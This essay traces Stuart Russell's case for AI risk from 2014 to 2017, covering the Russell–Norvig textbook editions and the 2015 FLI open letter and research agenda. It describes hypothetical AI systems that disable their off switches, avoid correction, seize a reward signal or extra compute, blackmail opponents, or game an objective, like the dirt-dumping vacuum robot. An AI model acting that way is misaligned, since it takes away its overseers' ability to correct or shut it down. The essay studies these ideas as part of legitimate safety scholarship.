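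In a simple invented example, a controller draws water from a river to irrigate a farm. The river supplies 100 units a week, and drawing *w* units produces a harvest of 2*w* − *w*²/100 tonnes, so each extra unit of water adds less than the one before. The people who live there value each unit of water left in the river as much as a tonne of crops, but the designer forgets the river and tells the controller to maximise the harvest. Here *n* is two and *k* is one.

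| Water drawn | Harvest (the controller's objective) | Water left in the river | Harvest plus river (what people value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | 50 | 125 |
| 60 | 84 | 40 | 124 |
| 80 | 96 | 20 | 116 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The controller draws all 100 units and leaves the river dry. The last 20 units add only 4 tonnes to the harvest, but the objective gives no value to water left in the river, so the controller uses all of it for even a tiny gain. Russell's word "often" matters because the controller empties the river only if river water helps crops.

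Greater capability makes the result worse. With a weak pump that can draw at most 60 units, the same controller with the same faulty objective produces a total of 124, almost the best possible. A stronger pump raises the harvest from 84 to 100 but lowers the total from 124 to 100. Someone who measured only the harvest would report an improvement. Russell could therefore argue that objectives which had worked well enough in weak systems might become dangerous in strong ones.

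The example also qualifies the claim that a small error in the objective can do great harm. If the designer remembers the river but values its water at 0.9 tonnes a unit instead of 1, the controller draws 55 units and the total falls only from 125 to 124.75, whereas leaving the river out reduces the total by a fifth. It is an open question whether errors about human values would behave like the wrong weight or like the missing river. In an answer published on Edge in 2015, Russell conceded that nobody yet understood how far better decision-making would increase the risk from small errors in value alignment.

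### How far the comment travelled

Organisations that already worked on long-term AI risk welcomed the comment at once. MIRI added a note to its own criticism of the Edge discussion, calling Russell's comment nice and observing that it made some of the same points. FHI introduced the passage as a description of its own position. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Russell advised, summarised it in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014). AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* uses the passage as a short statement of the problem, with almost no commentary.

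These groups had made much the same argument for years, and now quoted a co-author of the standard textbook making it. That shows how useful Russell's standing was to people outside the field, but it is poor evidence that he had persuaded anyone inside it, because all four already agreed with him.

Russell kept speaking to mixed audiences. In 2015 he gave a public lecture for CSER in Cambridge. Krakovna (2015), in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, says it covered containment, value alignment and common misconceptions. On 30 June he joined a panel at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy institute, on whether superintelligent computers were a threat. The other speakers included MIRI's director Nate Soares and the AI researchers Manuela Veloso and Ronald Arkin (Krakovna, 2015, *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*). By then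 Russell sat on FLI's board and held one of its grants, so he had a stake in the work being seen as important.

His fullest answer to colleagues is *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, an undated set of slides that FLI hosts, with the same title as the Cambridge lecture. In the slides, Russell sets out several misconceptions and four hostile responses to his argument, the first of which is "It'll never happen".

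### Distance, drives and the screwdriver

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the most confident claim about timing when he wrote in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool not a threat* that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". Russell wrote on his slides that few AI researchers believed superintelligence was close, and he listed "It's right around the corner" among the misconceptions. He argued that breakthroughs are hard to predict and preparation is slow. A research community needs time to develop standards and a conceptual framework, a global regulatory framework would take even longer if one proved necessary, and commercial and military momentum would keep growing in the meantime.

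He was less consistent about how probable the danger had to be. In the Edge comment he asked only for "a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility". This standard is too low, because many imagined disasters meet it, and a field that prepared for all of them would do little else. On the slides he wrote of a "non-negligible possibility in the medium term", which is easier to defend as a standard, though a critic like Brooks could dispute whether the danger meets it.

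Russell's argument does not depend on the malevolence that Brooks had also spoken of, or on the wish to dominate that Pinker had mentioned. He wrote on the slides that "one need assume only competent decision making". Pinker meant to reassure when he observed that intelligence is distinct from goals, but this is one of Russell's premises, because if intelligence does not bring good goals with it, someone has to put them in.

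Lanier objected instead that the danger lay in the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world. He argued that a cheap assassination drone kills people whether teenagers or software direct it, so society should control the drones and stop worrying about the algorithm. Russell answered in his slides that an internet connection is more than enough to affect humanity, since people do so with words. Lanier is right that controlling dangerous hardware would help against many threats, but it would not help much against a system that can persuade or pay people to act for it. With such a system, the quality of its decisions matters a great deal.

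Pinker repeated his objection, with a better argument, in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He argued that fear of a machine that pursues one goal and tramples on the others assumes that AI will arrive faster than people can design precautions. Progress was very slow, he wrote, and partial systems would provide plenty of feedback, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". By this argument, someone in the river example would notice the falling water after the first week and rewrite the objective.

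This is the central point of the dispute. Engineers do correct most faulty objectives this way. Russell would have to reply that the method fails once a system can foresee the correction and avoid it, or can do irreversible damage before anyone notices. Given his second premise, he had good reasons to think this possible, but he had no experiment to show that it would happen. Neither side could say how capable a system would have to be before correction stopped working.

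### Rutherford, Szilard and fusion

Russell used an episode from nuclear physics to support his claim that breakthroughs are hard to predict. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The next morning the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech, went for a walk and thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. Russell told the story in the Edge comment, on the slides, in his 2015 answer and in *Human Compatible*, where he wrote that the problem went from impossible to essentially solved in less than twenty-four hours.

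The story suits an audience of scientists because Rutherford was the best-informed person in his field. If he could be so wrong about it, then Brooks's expertise in robotics did not settle what would happen over several centuries.

Still, "essentially solved" is an overstatement. Szilard had the principle in 1933, but by Russell's own account in the Edge comment, he did not demonstrate a fission reaction in uranium until March 1939. He went home that night thinking that the world "was headed for grief". The FLI slides put this remark, undated, directly after the entry for 12 September 1933, so a reader could easily mistake the two events for one. More than five years passed between the idea and the demonstration, which is alarmingly short but long enough for people to react.

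One famous mistake also doesn't show how often confident denials are wrong. AI's own history includes the opposite mistake, which Russell also recounts in *Human Compatible*. In 1956 the field's founders expected a carefully selected group to make significant progress on language, abstraction and self-improving machines in one summer, and researchers are still working on those problems. Both stories show that experts forecast badly, which is a reason to prepare for early success as well as late success, but neither makes early success likely.

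Russell used his second nuclear comparison to argue that controlling AI is part of the job of building it. Fusion researchers must contain an extremely hot gas, and no one regards containment as a branch of ethics or an attack on fusion. He wrote on his slides, "It isn't 'Ethics of AI', it's common sense!" This explains why he had resisted Bryson's label in Beijing. Colleagues who think of safety as ethics, rather than as part of competent engineering, can leave it to someone else.

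The comparison is too favorable to AI, however. A fusion reactor that loses containment stops producing energy, so its builders cannot ignore the problem. A program with a badly chosen objective may work very well for its owner while harming other people, as the irrigation controller did by the only measure its designer had given it. Russell knew about the financial incentives, which he had described to GiveWell, and elsewhere on the slides he called the result an industry arms race. Researchers or regulators would have to insist on containment in AI, since physics does not require it as it does in fusion.

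Russell anticipated the suspicion that he wanted to stop research. To colleagues who said that nobody could control research, he listed cases from biology, including the restrictions that scientists placed on their own recombinant DNA experiments in 1975 and federal oversight of synthetic biology. But he did not ask for anything similar in AI. In November 2014 he wrote that no one in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, and he considered such regulation infeasible and misdirected given the benefits. In the slides, under the heading "You're just Luddites!!", he wrote that the idea was to let research continue by ensuring that its results were beneficial.

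### A different goal for the field

Russell's proposal in the Edge comment was in some ways more demanding than a limit on research. He wanted the field to stop pursuing pure intelligence and instead build intelligence "provably aligned with human values". His 2015 answer explained to Edge's general readership why the old goal was wrong. He wrote that being better at making decisions is different from making better decisions. AI had followed economics, statistics and operations research in treating the utility function as given from outside, so when a system behaved absurdly, its designers could praise the decisions and blame the function. Russell pointed out that nobody excuses a person this way, because people expect one another to learn what is desirable as well as how the world works.

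He therefore wanted machines to learn human values, and he suggested inverse reinforcement learning, a method he had worked on earlier. A domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee each morning would infer that its owner values coffee in those circumstances, without acquiring the goal of getting coffee for itself. Domestic robots and self-driving cars would need some knowledge of human values anyway, so researchers could begin the work without believing anything about superintelligence. This was probably the most attractive part of his case to sceptical colleagues.

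Russell was fairly hopeful in 2015 that machines could learn human values. He pointed to the enormous record in books and films of what people do and how others react, the ability of machines to share what they learn, and the strong commercial reasons for companies to get values right. He also thought that learning values was not intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works. This last point looks doubtful given the difficulties he listed himself, which were that humans are inconsistent and weak-willed and that their values vary from place to place. A machine can check a weather forecast against the next day's weather, but when a person acts against their own interest, it cannot tell from the action alone whether it was a mistake or a preference.

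Russell's proposal had changed by April 2017, when he gave the TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (Russell, 2017). He argued that a robot with the fixed objective of fetching coffee is more likely to succeed if it first disables its off switch, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." He had described this failure in 2014, but now he presented a design meant to avoid it.

The design has three principles. The robot's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is uncertain what those are, and it learns about them mainly by observing human choices. The second principle gives the robot a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot expects the person to do so only if it is doing something wrong. Since it does not know exactly what counts as wrong, the person's decision gives it useful information, and it serves its own objective better by leaving the switch alone.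 Russell said that he and his colleagues could prove such a robot beneficial to the human in this simple setting, and that its incentive to allow the shutdown depends directly on how uncertain it is. Broad uncertainty about human values was central to the talk, whereas in 2015 he had raised it as the last of his reasons for optimism.

TED's curator, Chris Anderson, asked what would happen when a superintelligent robot had read enough to decide that knowledge is better than ignorance and rewrote its own goals. Russell answered that the robot was supposed to learn, and would become more certain only as it became more correct. Designers have to ensure this, because a robot that grew certain of a wrong account of human preferences would lose its reason to accept correction when it most needed it. Anderson then suggested hardwiring obedience to anyone who reached for the switch. Russell rejected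 that too, giving the example of a self-driving car carrying a five-year-old.

He did not claim to have solved the problem. He told the audience that the hardest part was that a machine has to weigh many people's preferences against one another. He imagined one robot that delays the UN secretary-general's plane so that its owner can attend an anniversary dinner, and another that abandons its hungry owner because people in South Sudan need it more. He asked for help from economists, sociologists and moral philosophers. One copy of the talk had about 1.47 million views. He had told the audience that he was trying to change the definition of AI, but only his colleagues could make that change.

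### What changed after 2017

In *Human Compatible*, Russell addressed those colleagues again, and in the preface he hoped to convince specialists to rethink their fundamental assumptions. The field calls a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, and he now argued that this definition was the mistake because it takes the objectives for granted. He still considered superhuman AI quite unlikely within the next few years, but his tone had sharpened. He accused part of the AI community of "denialism" and compared it with a bus driver who heads for a cliff and promises the passengers that the fuel will run out first.

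He had also found an example in systems that were already running. Social media companies use algorithms to choose what each user sees, typically to maximise the chance of a click. Russell argued that such an algorithm can learn to change the user as well as the selection, because a person with more predictable tastes is easier to please. This is the mechanism he had described in 2014, in which the objective omits a variable, here the user's state of mind, and the algorithm pushes it toward an extreme. He also listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, a claim that goes far beyond what the mechanism can establish.

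By July 2024, Russell could assume that people who worked on AI safety, at least, accepted much of his case. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) told such an audience that they had to plan for systems that exceed human capabilities. He said they might disagree about when such systems would arrive, but almost no one thought them impossible, and most of them considered human control essential. Eleven years earlier, the panel in Beijing had spent part of its time arguing over whether humanity faces existential threats at all.

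## How the standard AI textbook treated risk, edition by edition

Russell raised the subject of superintelligence in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Norvig, long before he gave talks about it. The book's four editions came out in 1995, 2003, 2010 and 2020. The 2010 edition, which students were still using between 2014 and 2017, already contained several pages on human extinction. The biggest change came in 2020, when Russell and Norvig told students that the field's usual way of giving machines an objective was probably wrong in the long run.

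### The closing pages of 1995 and 2003

According to Russell's later account, the first edition's final section, "What If We Do Succeed?", left that question open. It gave students no argument for worrying about it.

The preface to the second edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* ends a long list of changes with one sentence about a new section on the ethical implications of AI. The section is in the concluding part of the book. It could not have covered the works by Yudkowsky and Omohundro that the third edition cites, because the textbook dates both to 2008.

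### Outsiders' arguments in the 2010 edition

The first chapter of the third edition, which some sources date to 2009, introduces artificial general intelligence (AGI), the search for one algorithm that can learn and act in any environment. According to *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a 2011 post on the online forum LessWrong, Russell and Norvig then add that guaranteeing "Friendly AI is also a concern", cite Yudkowsky and Omohundro, and promise to return to the matter in chapter 26. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for AI designed from the start not to harm people.

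Section 26.3, "The Ethics and Risks of Developing Artificial Intelligence", covers six risks. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) lists them and reproduces much of the text. People might lose their jobs, have too much or too little leisure, or lose their sense of being unique. Someone might use AI for undesirable ends, and nobody might be accountable for what it does. Each of these five risks gets one or two paragraphs. The sixth, that the success of AI might mean the end of the human race, gets three and a half pages.

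Russell and Norvig ask there whether an AI system is riskier than ordinary software, and look for the answer in the parts of an agent that the book explains. A system's estimate of the state of the world may be wrong, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that isn't happening and launches a counterattack. Its utility function may be wrong, or its learning may turn it into something its designers did not intend.

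As an example of a faulty utility function, they imagine a system told to minimise human suffering, summed over time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people suffer 10 units a year and the system counts each unit as −1 over a hundred years. The total is −1,000 if it does nothing and −10 if it removes 99 per cent of all suffering. If everyone dies painlessly on the first day, the total is 0, the highest score possible. Each year of delay lowers the score, so the system's best decision is to end the human race as soon as possible. Like the designer of the irrigation controller, who left out the river, this system's designer has left out everything people value apart from not suffering.

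Russell and Norvig consider learning the most serious source of risk, and the only one unique to AI. They quote Good on the intelligence explosion, including his condition that the machine be docile. They then cite Yudkowsky's argument that designers should build in friendliness from the start but expect their designs to have flaws and the system to change. They reject a static utility function because a powerful AI given the prevailing morals of 1800 would now be fighting to restore slavery. But a system that can revise its values could also go wrong. It might learn that people think it moral to kill insects partly because insect brains are primitive, and apply the same reasoning to humans.

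Russell and Norvig describe the task as mechanism design, an economics term for setting the rules under which self-interested agents interact, which they cover in a section of chapter 17. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI had mostly written about keeping one system's goals benevolent as it rewrote itself, so the phrase "checks and balances" partly translated their concern into the textbook's vocabulary. This probably made the problem look more familiar to computer scientists. It also left out a disagreement. Omohundro had argued that a capable system would protect its utility function from change, whereas Russell and Norvig worried mainly about systems whose values drift.

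Russell and Norvig credit Omohundro with the suggestion that even an innocuous chess program could endanger society. They add an idea from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might take over the earth's resources to build supercomputers. They conclude that a program able to learn and alter itself needs "safeguards", even if its owner only wants it to play chess. They had no safeguards to teach, however, and the section gives no method for working on the problem.

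Still, this was a clear statement of the outsiders' case in the field's own textbook, about four years before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Russell and Norvig did little to draw attention to it. In the preface to the third edition, they estimate that about a fifth of the material is new, but their list of major changes does not include risk. The three and a half pages on extinction make up about a third of one per cent of the main text. In the acknowledgements, they thank Yudkowsky and Omohundro for especially helpful comments, alongside Dietterich, Etzioni, Grosz and Selman from the AAAI panel, but do not say what anyone commented on. At least some outsiders were evidently in touch with Russell and Norvig well before 2014.

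### Reach and authority between 2010 and 2020

The book was widely taught. In the second edition the authors counted more than 600 universities and colleges that had adopted the first, and in the third they counted over 1,000 schools. In 2013 MIRI put the number at 1,200 universities and ranked the book 22nd among the most-cited publications in computer science. By the time *Human Compatible* came out, Russell's publisher claimed that over 1,300 universities in 118 countries used the textbook. AI4K12, an American initiative for teaching AI in schools, lists the third edition as the standard textbook for undergraduate AI courses.

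The standard textbook's mention of long-term AI risk in 2010 did not make the subject respectable, in Russell's view. He wrote that by the time of the third edition many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but that they were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". Four years after that edition, he told GiveWell that the topic still had a poor reputation. One reason may be that established researchers seldom read introductory textbooks in their own field, and an undergraduate who read this one in 2010 was unlikely to be a senior researcher by 2014.

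Between 2014 and 2017, then, the textbook mattered mainly because Russell had co-written it. People who had never opened chapter 26 could learn from a newspaper or a lecture introduction that the man warning about AI had written the textbook on it. MIRI had seen the value of this in 2013, when it wrote that it was happy to see its work get such mainstream academic exposure. Judea Pearl, a leading researcher on probability and causation in AI, wrote in his endorsement of *Human Compatible* that "unlike outside alarmists and futurists," Russell was a leading authority on AI. Pearl also contributed to the fourth edition of the textbook, but he credited *Human Compatible* with converting him to Russell's concerns.

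The 2010 passage also gained some authority that Russell and Norvig may not have intended. Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* opens its general argument by saying that the standard undergraduate textbook "assesses" that superintelligence "might mean the end of the human race". The quoted phrase comes from the heading of the textbook's sixth risk, where the subject is AI rather than superintelligence. Russell and Norvig took the possibility seriously, but "assesses" is too strong a word for a heading that contains the word "might".

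### The fourth edition's attack on the fixed objective

In the 2010 edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig mostly reported other people's worries. In the fourth edition they gave their own views and moved the discussion of risk to the first chapter. They described what they called the standard model, in which people give a machine a fully specified objective and the machine pursues it. They wrote that this model had been a useful guide to research since the field began but was "probably not the right model in the long run".

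They explain that an artificial task, such as chess or finding the shortest path, comes with its objective built in, while a real-world task usually doesn't. A self-driving car told only to be safe would stay in the garage, because any journey carries some risk. Someone has to decide how much risk to accept to reach the destination, how much the car may annoy other drivers and how roughly it may brake, and these questions are difficult to answer in advance.

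Even chess becomes a problem if the machine can act beyond the board. It might blackmail its opponent, bribe the audience to rustle during the opponent's thinking time, or hijack extra computing power, all of which follow logically if winning is its only objective. The dangerous chess program, which the 2010 edition had credited to Omohundro, was now an ordinary teaching example without his name.

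The authors also reply to the argument, which Pinker had made on Edge, that people can correct machines as they go along. They agree that this works in a laboratory, where researchers can reset the system, fix the objective and try again. But they write that the approach "is no longer viable" for increasingly capable systems deployed in the real world. This is too strong as a general statement, since companies correct deployed software all the time. The textbook would have been more convincing if it had limited the claim to cases where correction fails.

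Later in the chapter, in "Risks and Benefits of AI", Russell and Norvig compare humans to gorillas, whose future now depends on a related species that became more intelligent. They raise the possibility that people should stop work on AI and give up its benefits. But they reject the comparison of AI to a black box from outer space because people design AI systems, so a machine that took control would be the result of a design failure. That argument makes designers responsible for preventing the failure, but it doesn't show that they will be able to.

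The textbook's choice of authorities also changed. It now mentions Yudkowsky and Omohundro together in one sentence, then cites Turing's 1951 lecture and a 1960 warning by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener had watched a checkers program learn to beat its creator, and wrote that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. These older sources would make it harder for a sceptical student to dismiss the concern as a recent idea from futurists.

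Russell and Norvig propose the solution Russell had presented in his TED talk, a machine that is uncertain about the human objectives it pursues. The 2010 edition had also rejected a static utility function, on the grounds that morals change. The new objection is that designers cannot write human preferences down completely, which applies even if morals stay the same.

### How much of the book changed with it

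Russell and Norvig admit that almost all research had followed the standard model and that "almost all of the technical material in this edition" therefore does too. The tables of contents support this. The fourth-edition page counts below come from the Global Edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, which numbers some chapters differently from the American edition.

| Part of the book | Third edition | Fourth edition |
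|---|---|---|
| Opening chapter | A remark on Friendly AI | A subsection on beneficial machines; a section on risks and benefits (about 3 pages) |
| Technical chapters | No section devoted to uncertain objectives | "Unknown Preferences" (about 4 pages); "Apprenticeship and Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (about 3 pages); a passage on assistance games |
| Closing chapters | Ethics and risks (about 6 pages); "What If AI Does Succeed?" (at most 2 pages) | "The Ethics of AI" (about 19 pages) |

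The two technical sections take up about seven pages of a main text of more than a thousand. Assistance games, which model a machine trying to help a person whose objective it does not fully know, take up some more pages. Most of the course therefore teaches students to optimise fixed objectives, which chapter 1 describes as inadequate.

This is less inconsistent than it sounds. Russell and Norvig held that the standard model suits tasks such as finding the shortest path, so the chapters on search hardly needed rewriting. A textbook can also teach only what researchers have worked out, and although the 2020 edition restated the field's goal, methods for reaching it were only beginning to appear. They called the results within the new framework "early". In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) conceded that the standard model had been increasingly successful but predicted that it would become progressively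 untenable in real-world applications.

Norvig's description suggests that the 19 pages on ethics don't mainly reflect concern about superintelligence either. According to the Foresight Institute's summary of a talk he gave, the difficult part of AI is deciding what to optimise, a point on which he agrees with Russell. But the topics it lists as becoming more prominent are ethics, fairness, privacy, diversity and lethal autonomous weapons, not losing control of machines.

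### What students are likely to read

In the preface to the third edition, Russell and Norvig allow about a week of lectures for each of the 27 chapters, so the whole book takes two semesters. Lecturers with one semester choose which chapters to teach, and in 2010 they could easily leave out the second-to-last, which contained the pages on extinction. Moving the argument to the introduction was therefore perhaps as important as strengthening it, especially since AI has gone from an elective to a required subject, according to the Foresight Institute's summary.

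The adoption figures count institutions that have used the book in any way, so they don't show how many lecturers teach the passages on risk. Neither the authors nor MIRI reports how many courses assign those passages or set examination questions on them. Rival textbooks did not necessarily treat the issues in depth. *Social and Ethical Consequences*, a section from an earlier edition of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes autonomous agents as a profound discontinuity in technology but says it can only "skim the surface" of the issues.

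The fourth edition appears to be the latest. Pearson published it in the United States on 28 April 2020 (Russell and Norvig, 2020, *Artificial Intelligence*), and the Global Edition, which Pearson dates to 29 July 2024, is still the fourth (Russell and Norvig, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence*).

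## The open letter and research agenda of January 2015

In early January 2015, 79 people met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Within ten days of its close, the organisers had published an open letter and a list of research problems, and Elon Musk had promised $10 million for work on them. Russell, Dietterich and Horvitz head the list of signatories, though the letter does not mention superintelligence, loss of control or extinction.

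### A closed meeting in San Juan

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist and FLI president who called the meeting, came from outside AI research. So did Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who had helped found both FLI and CSER. Tallinn funded the whole conference, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016).

The scientific committee had much better credentials in AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members, nine of whom worked in the field. They were Russell, Horvitz, Selman, Norvig, Shanahan, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Francesca Rossi of the University of Padua, who was president of IJCAI. The other two were Tegmark and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. A professor invited by these colleagues had little reason to expect an amateur event. Horvitz is not on FLI's list of participants,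 so he seems to have helped with the conference without attending.

FLI invited no journalists and did not announce the conference until it was over. It also promised that nobody would share a talk or statement without the speaker's permission. This was stricter than the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they hear at a meeting but not reveal who said it. With this privacy, researchers who had reputations to protect could more easily speculate about superintelligence. It also means that outsiders cannot check how the participants argued or whether anyone changed their mind.

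The programme brought together people who seldom shared a stage. On Sunday afternoon Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", where Selman probably showed his slides on how opinion had changed since 2009. Vinge and Yudkowsky then joined Shanahan and DeepMind's Shane Legg on the discussion panel. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky had been on the 2009 AAAI panel, but both were in San Juan to answer questions, along with several colleagues from MIRI and FHI.

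The other four sessions covered the economy, the law, the prospects for human-level AI, and an overview of all the subjects. Russell gave the overview's talk on the long term. Dietterich sat on the law and ethics panel with Google's general counsel. Industry researchers included Ilya Sutskever, who worked on neural networks at Google. On two afternoons, participants had more than two hours for small discussion groups on the beach.

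Most of the AI researchers at the conference guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, according to an FLI text that Pressenza republished. But they had all accepted an invitation to discuss the future of AI, so their guesses are a poor guide to opinion in the field.

### What a signatory had to accept

The short letter is mostly about AI's successes. AAAI's *AI Magazine* printed it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It begins with the previous twenty years of research on intelligent agents, systems that perceive their surroundings and act on them. Statistical methods, data and computing power had brought "remarkable successes" in tasks such as speech recognition and translation. Investment grew because even small improvements were now worth large sums. The signatories saw a broad consensus that AI research was progressing steadily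 and would probably affect society more. They thought it might help to eradicate disease and poverty.

The letter's only hint of danger is the phrase "avoiding potential pitfalls". The signatories recommend more research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They call this research important and timely, and say there are concrete directions to pursue now.

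A researcher who signed the letter had to believe that AI was advancing and that some work on making it reliable and useful could start immediately. The letter contains no probability of catastrophe, no date for human-level AI, and no proposal to slow or regulate research. Someone who considered superintelligence impossible could still sign to support work on safer cars.

In a more ambitious sentence, the signatories call the new research a significant expansion of AI, which until then had focused largely on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose". This is a mild form of Russell's complaint that the field left the choice of objective to someone else. A reader could agree with the sentence without accepting his conclusion that powerful systems with the wrong objective might be impossible to correct.

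### The order of the names

In the list of signatories, Selman and Rossi come directly after Russell, Dietterich and Horvitz, and the founders of DeepMind come next. Three leading deep learning researchers appear together a little further down: Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory; Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto and Google; and Bengio. Norvig and Etzioni follow. Other early signatories include Tom Mitchell and Alan Mackworth, both former presidents of AAAI, and Leslie Kaelbling, who founded the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

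Musk is 37th on the printed list, Bostrom 45th, Hawking 46th and Yudkowsky 48th. Somebody probably arranged the names, because they fall into neat groups with AI researchers first, although the magazine's editor wrote that they appeared "in order and as they signed". Newspaper readers had seen the April 2014 article under Hawking's name, but anyone reading this list would see the leaders of the AI field first.

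Signing the letter committed researchers to little. At least seven members of the 2009 panel signed, and they could do so without giving up the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion. Bengio signed in the same month that he suggested AI might hit a wall at about the human level. Such doubts among signatories led GiveWell to question what a signature meant.

The total number of signatures is even weaker evidence. *AI Magazine* counted nearly 7,000 by the time it went to press, and FLI's annual report gives 8,600. But signatories included self-described artists, filmmakers, health-care workers and students as well as computer scientists, and neither total separates the AI researchers from the rest.

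An open letter could also get wide support without mild wording. In July 2015 Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, presented another FLI letter at IJCAI, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. FLI reported that by the end of the year the letter had more than 20,000 signatures, including over 3,000 from AI and robotics researchers. Researchers were evidently willing to sign a specific and controversial demand when they agreed with it. The organisers of the January letter did not ask signatories whether they agreed that AI might escape human control, so its wide support does not show how many did.

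### Four engineering terms

The letter referred readers to a longer paper of the same title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), for examples of the research it recommended. Daniel Dewey was a research fellow at FHI who had previously worked at Google. Two of FLI's organisers contributed heavily to the first draft, and Dietterich, Horvitz and Selman were among those who commented on it.

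The paper begins with short-term questions, most of which have nothing to do with superintelligence. The authors ask which jobs machines will take over first, whether a basic income would help the people who lose them, and who is liable when a self-driving car crashes. If such cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, they write, manufacturers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. They also discuss privacy and autonomous weapons.

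"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" lists four kinds of problem for computer scientists: verification, validity, security and control. It uses the same four headings for long-term research. The table gives one problem of each kind.

| Heading | The engineer's question | Short-term problem | Long-term problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Proving that a self-driving car stays within set limits | Proving that a program that rewrites itself will remain safe |
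| Validity | Did I build the right system? | A robot vacuum cleaner with a badly chosen goal | An objective that covers what people value in every area of life |
| Security | Can anyone manipulate it? | Keeping intruders out | Keeping a dangerous system in |
| Control | If I built it wrong, can I fix it? | Passing control from car to driver | Shutting down a system that has reason to prevent it |

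The difference between verification and validity matters most for the argument. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The proof can be correct and the system still harmful if φ is false in the real world or ψ is not what people want. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" takes an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its container. Suppose the floor has 10 grams of dirt. A robot that cleans once scores 10, but one that then dumps the dirt and collects it again nine times scores 100, and the floor ends up no cleaner. A proof that the robot maximises the dirt it collects would still be correct. It could not show that the designer should have asked for a clean floor, because nobody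 has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

The long-term verification problem comes from mathematical logic. Suppose a program may replace itself only with a successor it can prove safe, and the successor will act only when it can prove the action is safe. The first program then has to trust the successor's proofs. If both use the same rules of reasoning, the first program has to prove that those rules never produce a contradiction, because anything follows from a contradiction, including that a dangerous action is safe. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent system of rules strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The authors did not know whether anyone could get around this obstacle. Their sources included a technical report by two researchers at MIRI.

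The version that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) later posted online describes the other long-term problems in full. Under validity, they consider encoding an entire body of law in a utility function. Even a literal encoding is far beyond anyone's ability, and it would be unsatisfactory because legislators assume that people with ordinary human values will interpret the law. Training with rewards has a different weakness, because a very capable system may learn to take control of the reward signal. The authors suggest inverse reinforcement learning as one possible approach.

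Under security, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" proposes "containers" for systems whose behaviour nobody can yet guarantee, and suggests designing each system together with its container so that engineers know what the container must withstand. Under control, it repeats Omohundro's argument that a system with a task to finish has reason to avoid being switched off. A system without this tendency is called corrigible, a term from a paper by Yudkowsky and three colleagues at MIRI and FHI. The agenda suggests that it might be possible to design a utility function that gives a system no reason to resist being switched off.

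The familiar headings made these ideas much easier for computer scientists to take seriously. The research agenda quotes Weld and Etzioni, both well-established AI researchers, who had written in 1994 that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe". Verification extends quite naturally from present software to future systems, but control does not. An engineer who designs the handover in a self-driving car assumes that the car has no tendency to keep the driver from the wheel, whereas the long-term problem arises only if a system has such a tendency. A reader might accept the first problem and still doubt that the second would ever occur.

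"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" justifies work on the long-term problems by comparing it to home insurance. A modest premium is sensible even if the house will probably never burn down, and likewise the chance of very capable AI needs only to be non-negligible to justify the research. This is a better standard than the "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" in Russell's Edge comment, because it weighs the danger against the cost of preparing for it. The comparison is imperfect because nobody had figures for superintelligence like those insurers have for house fires, and the research might fail, whereas insurance pays out after a fire.

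"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" ends with the intelligence explosion and quotes insiders for support. It first quotes the 2009 panel, including its "overall skepticism" and its request for further research, and then Horvitz's question in the AI100 memo about a dangerous superintelligence. It mentions MIRI's work only after these. It also rejects the label "anti-AI" for its agenda, which suggests that some colleagues had already applied it.

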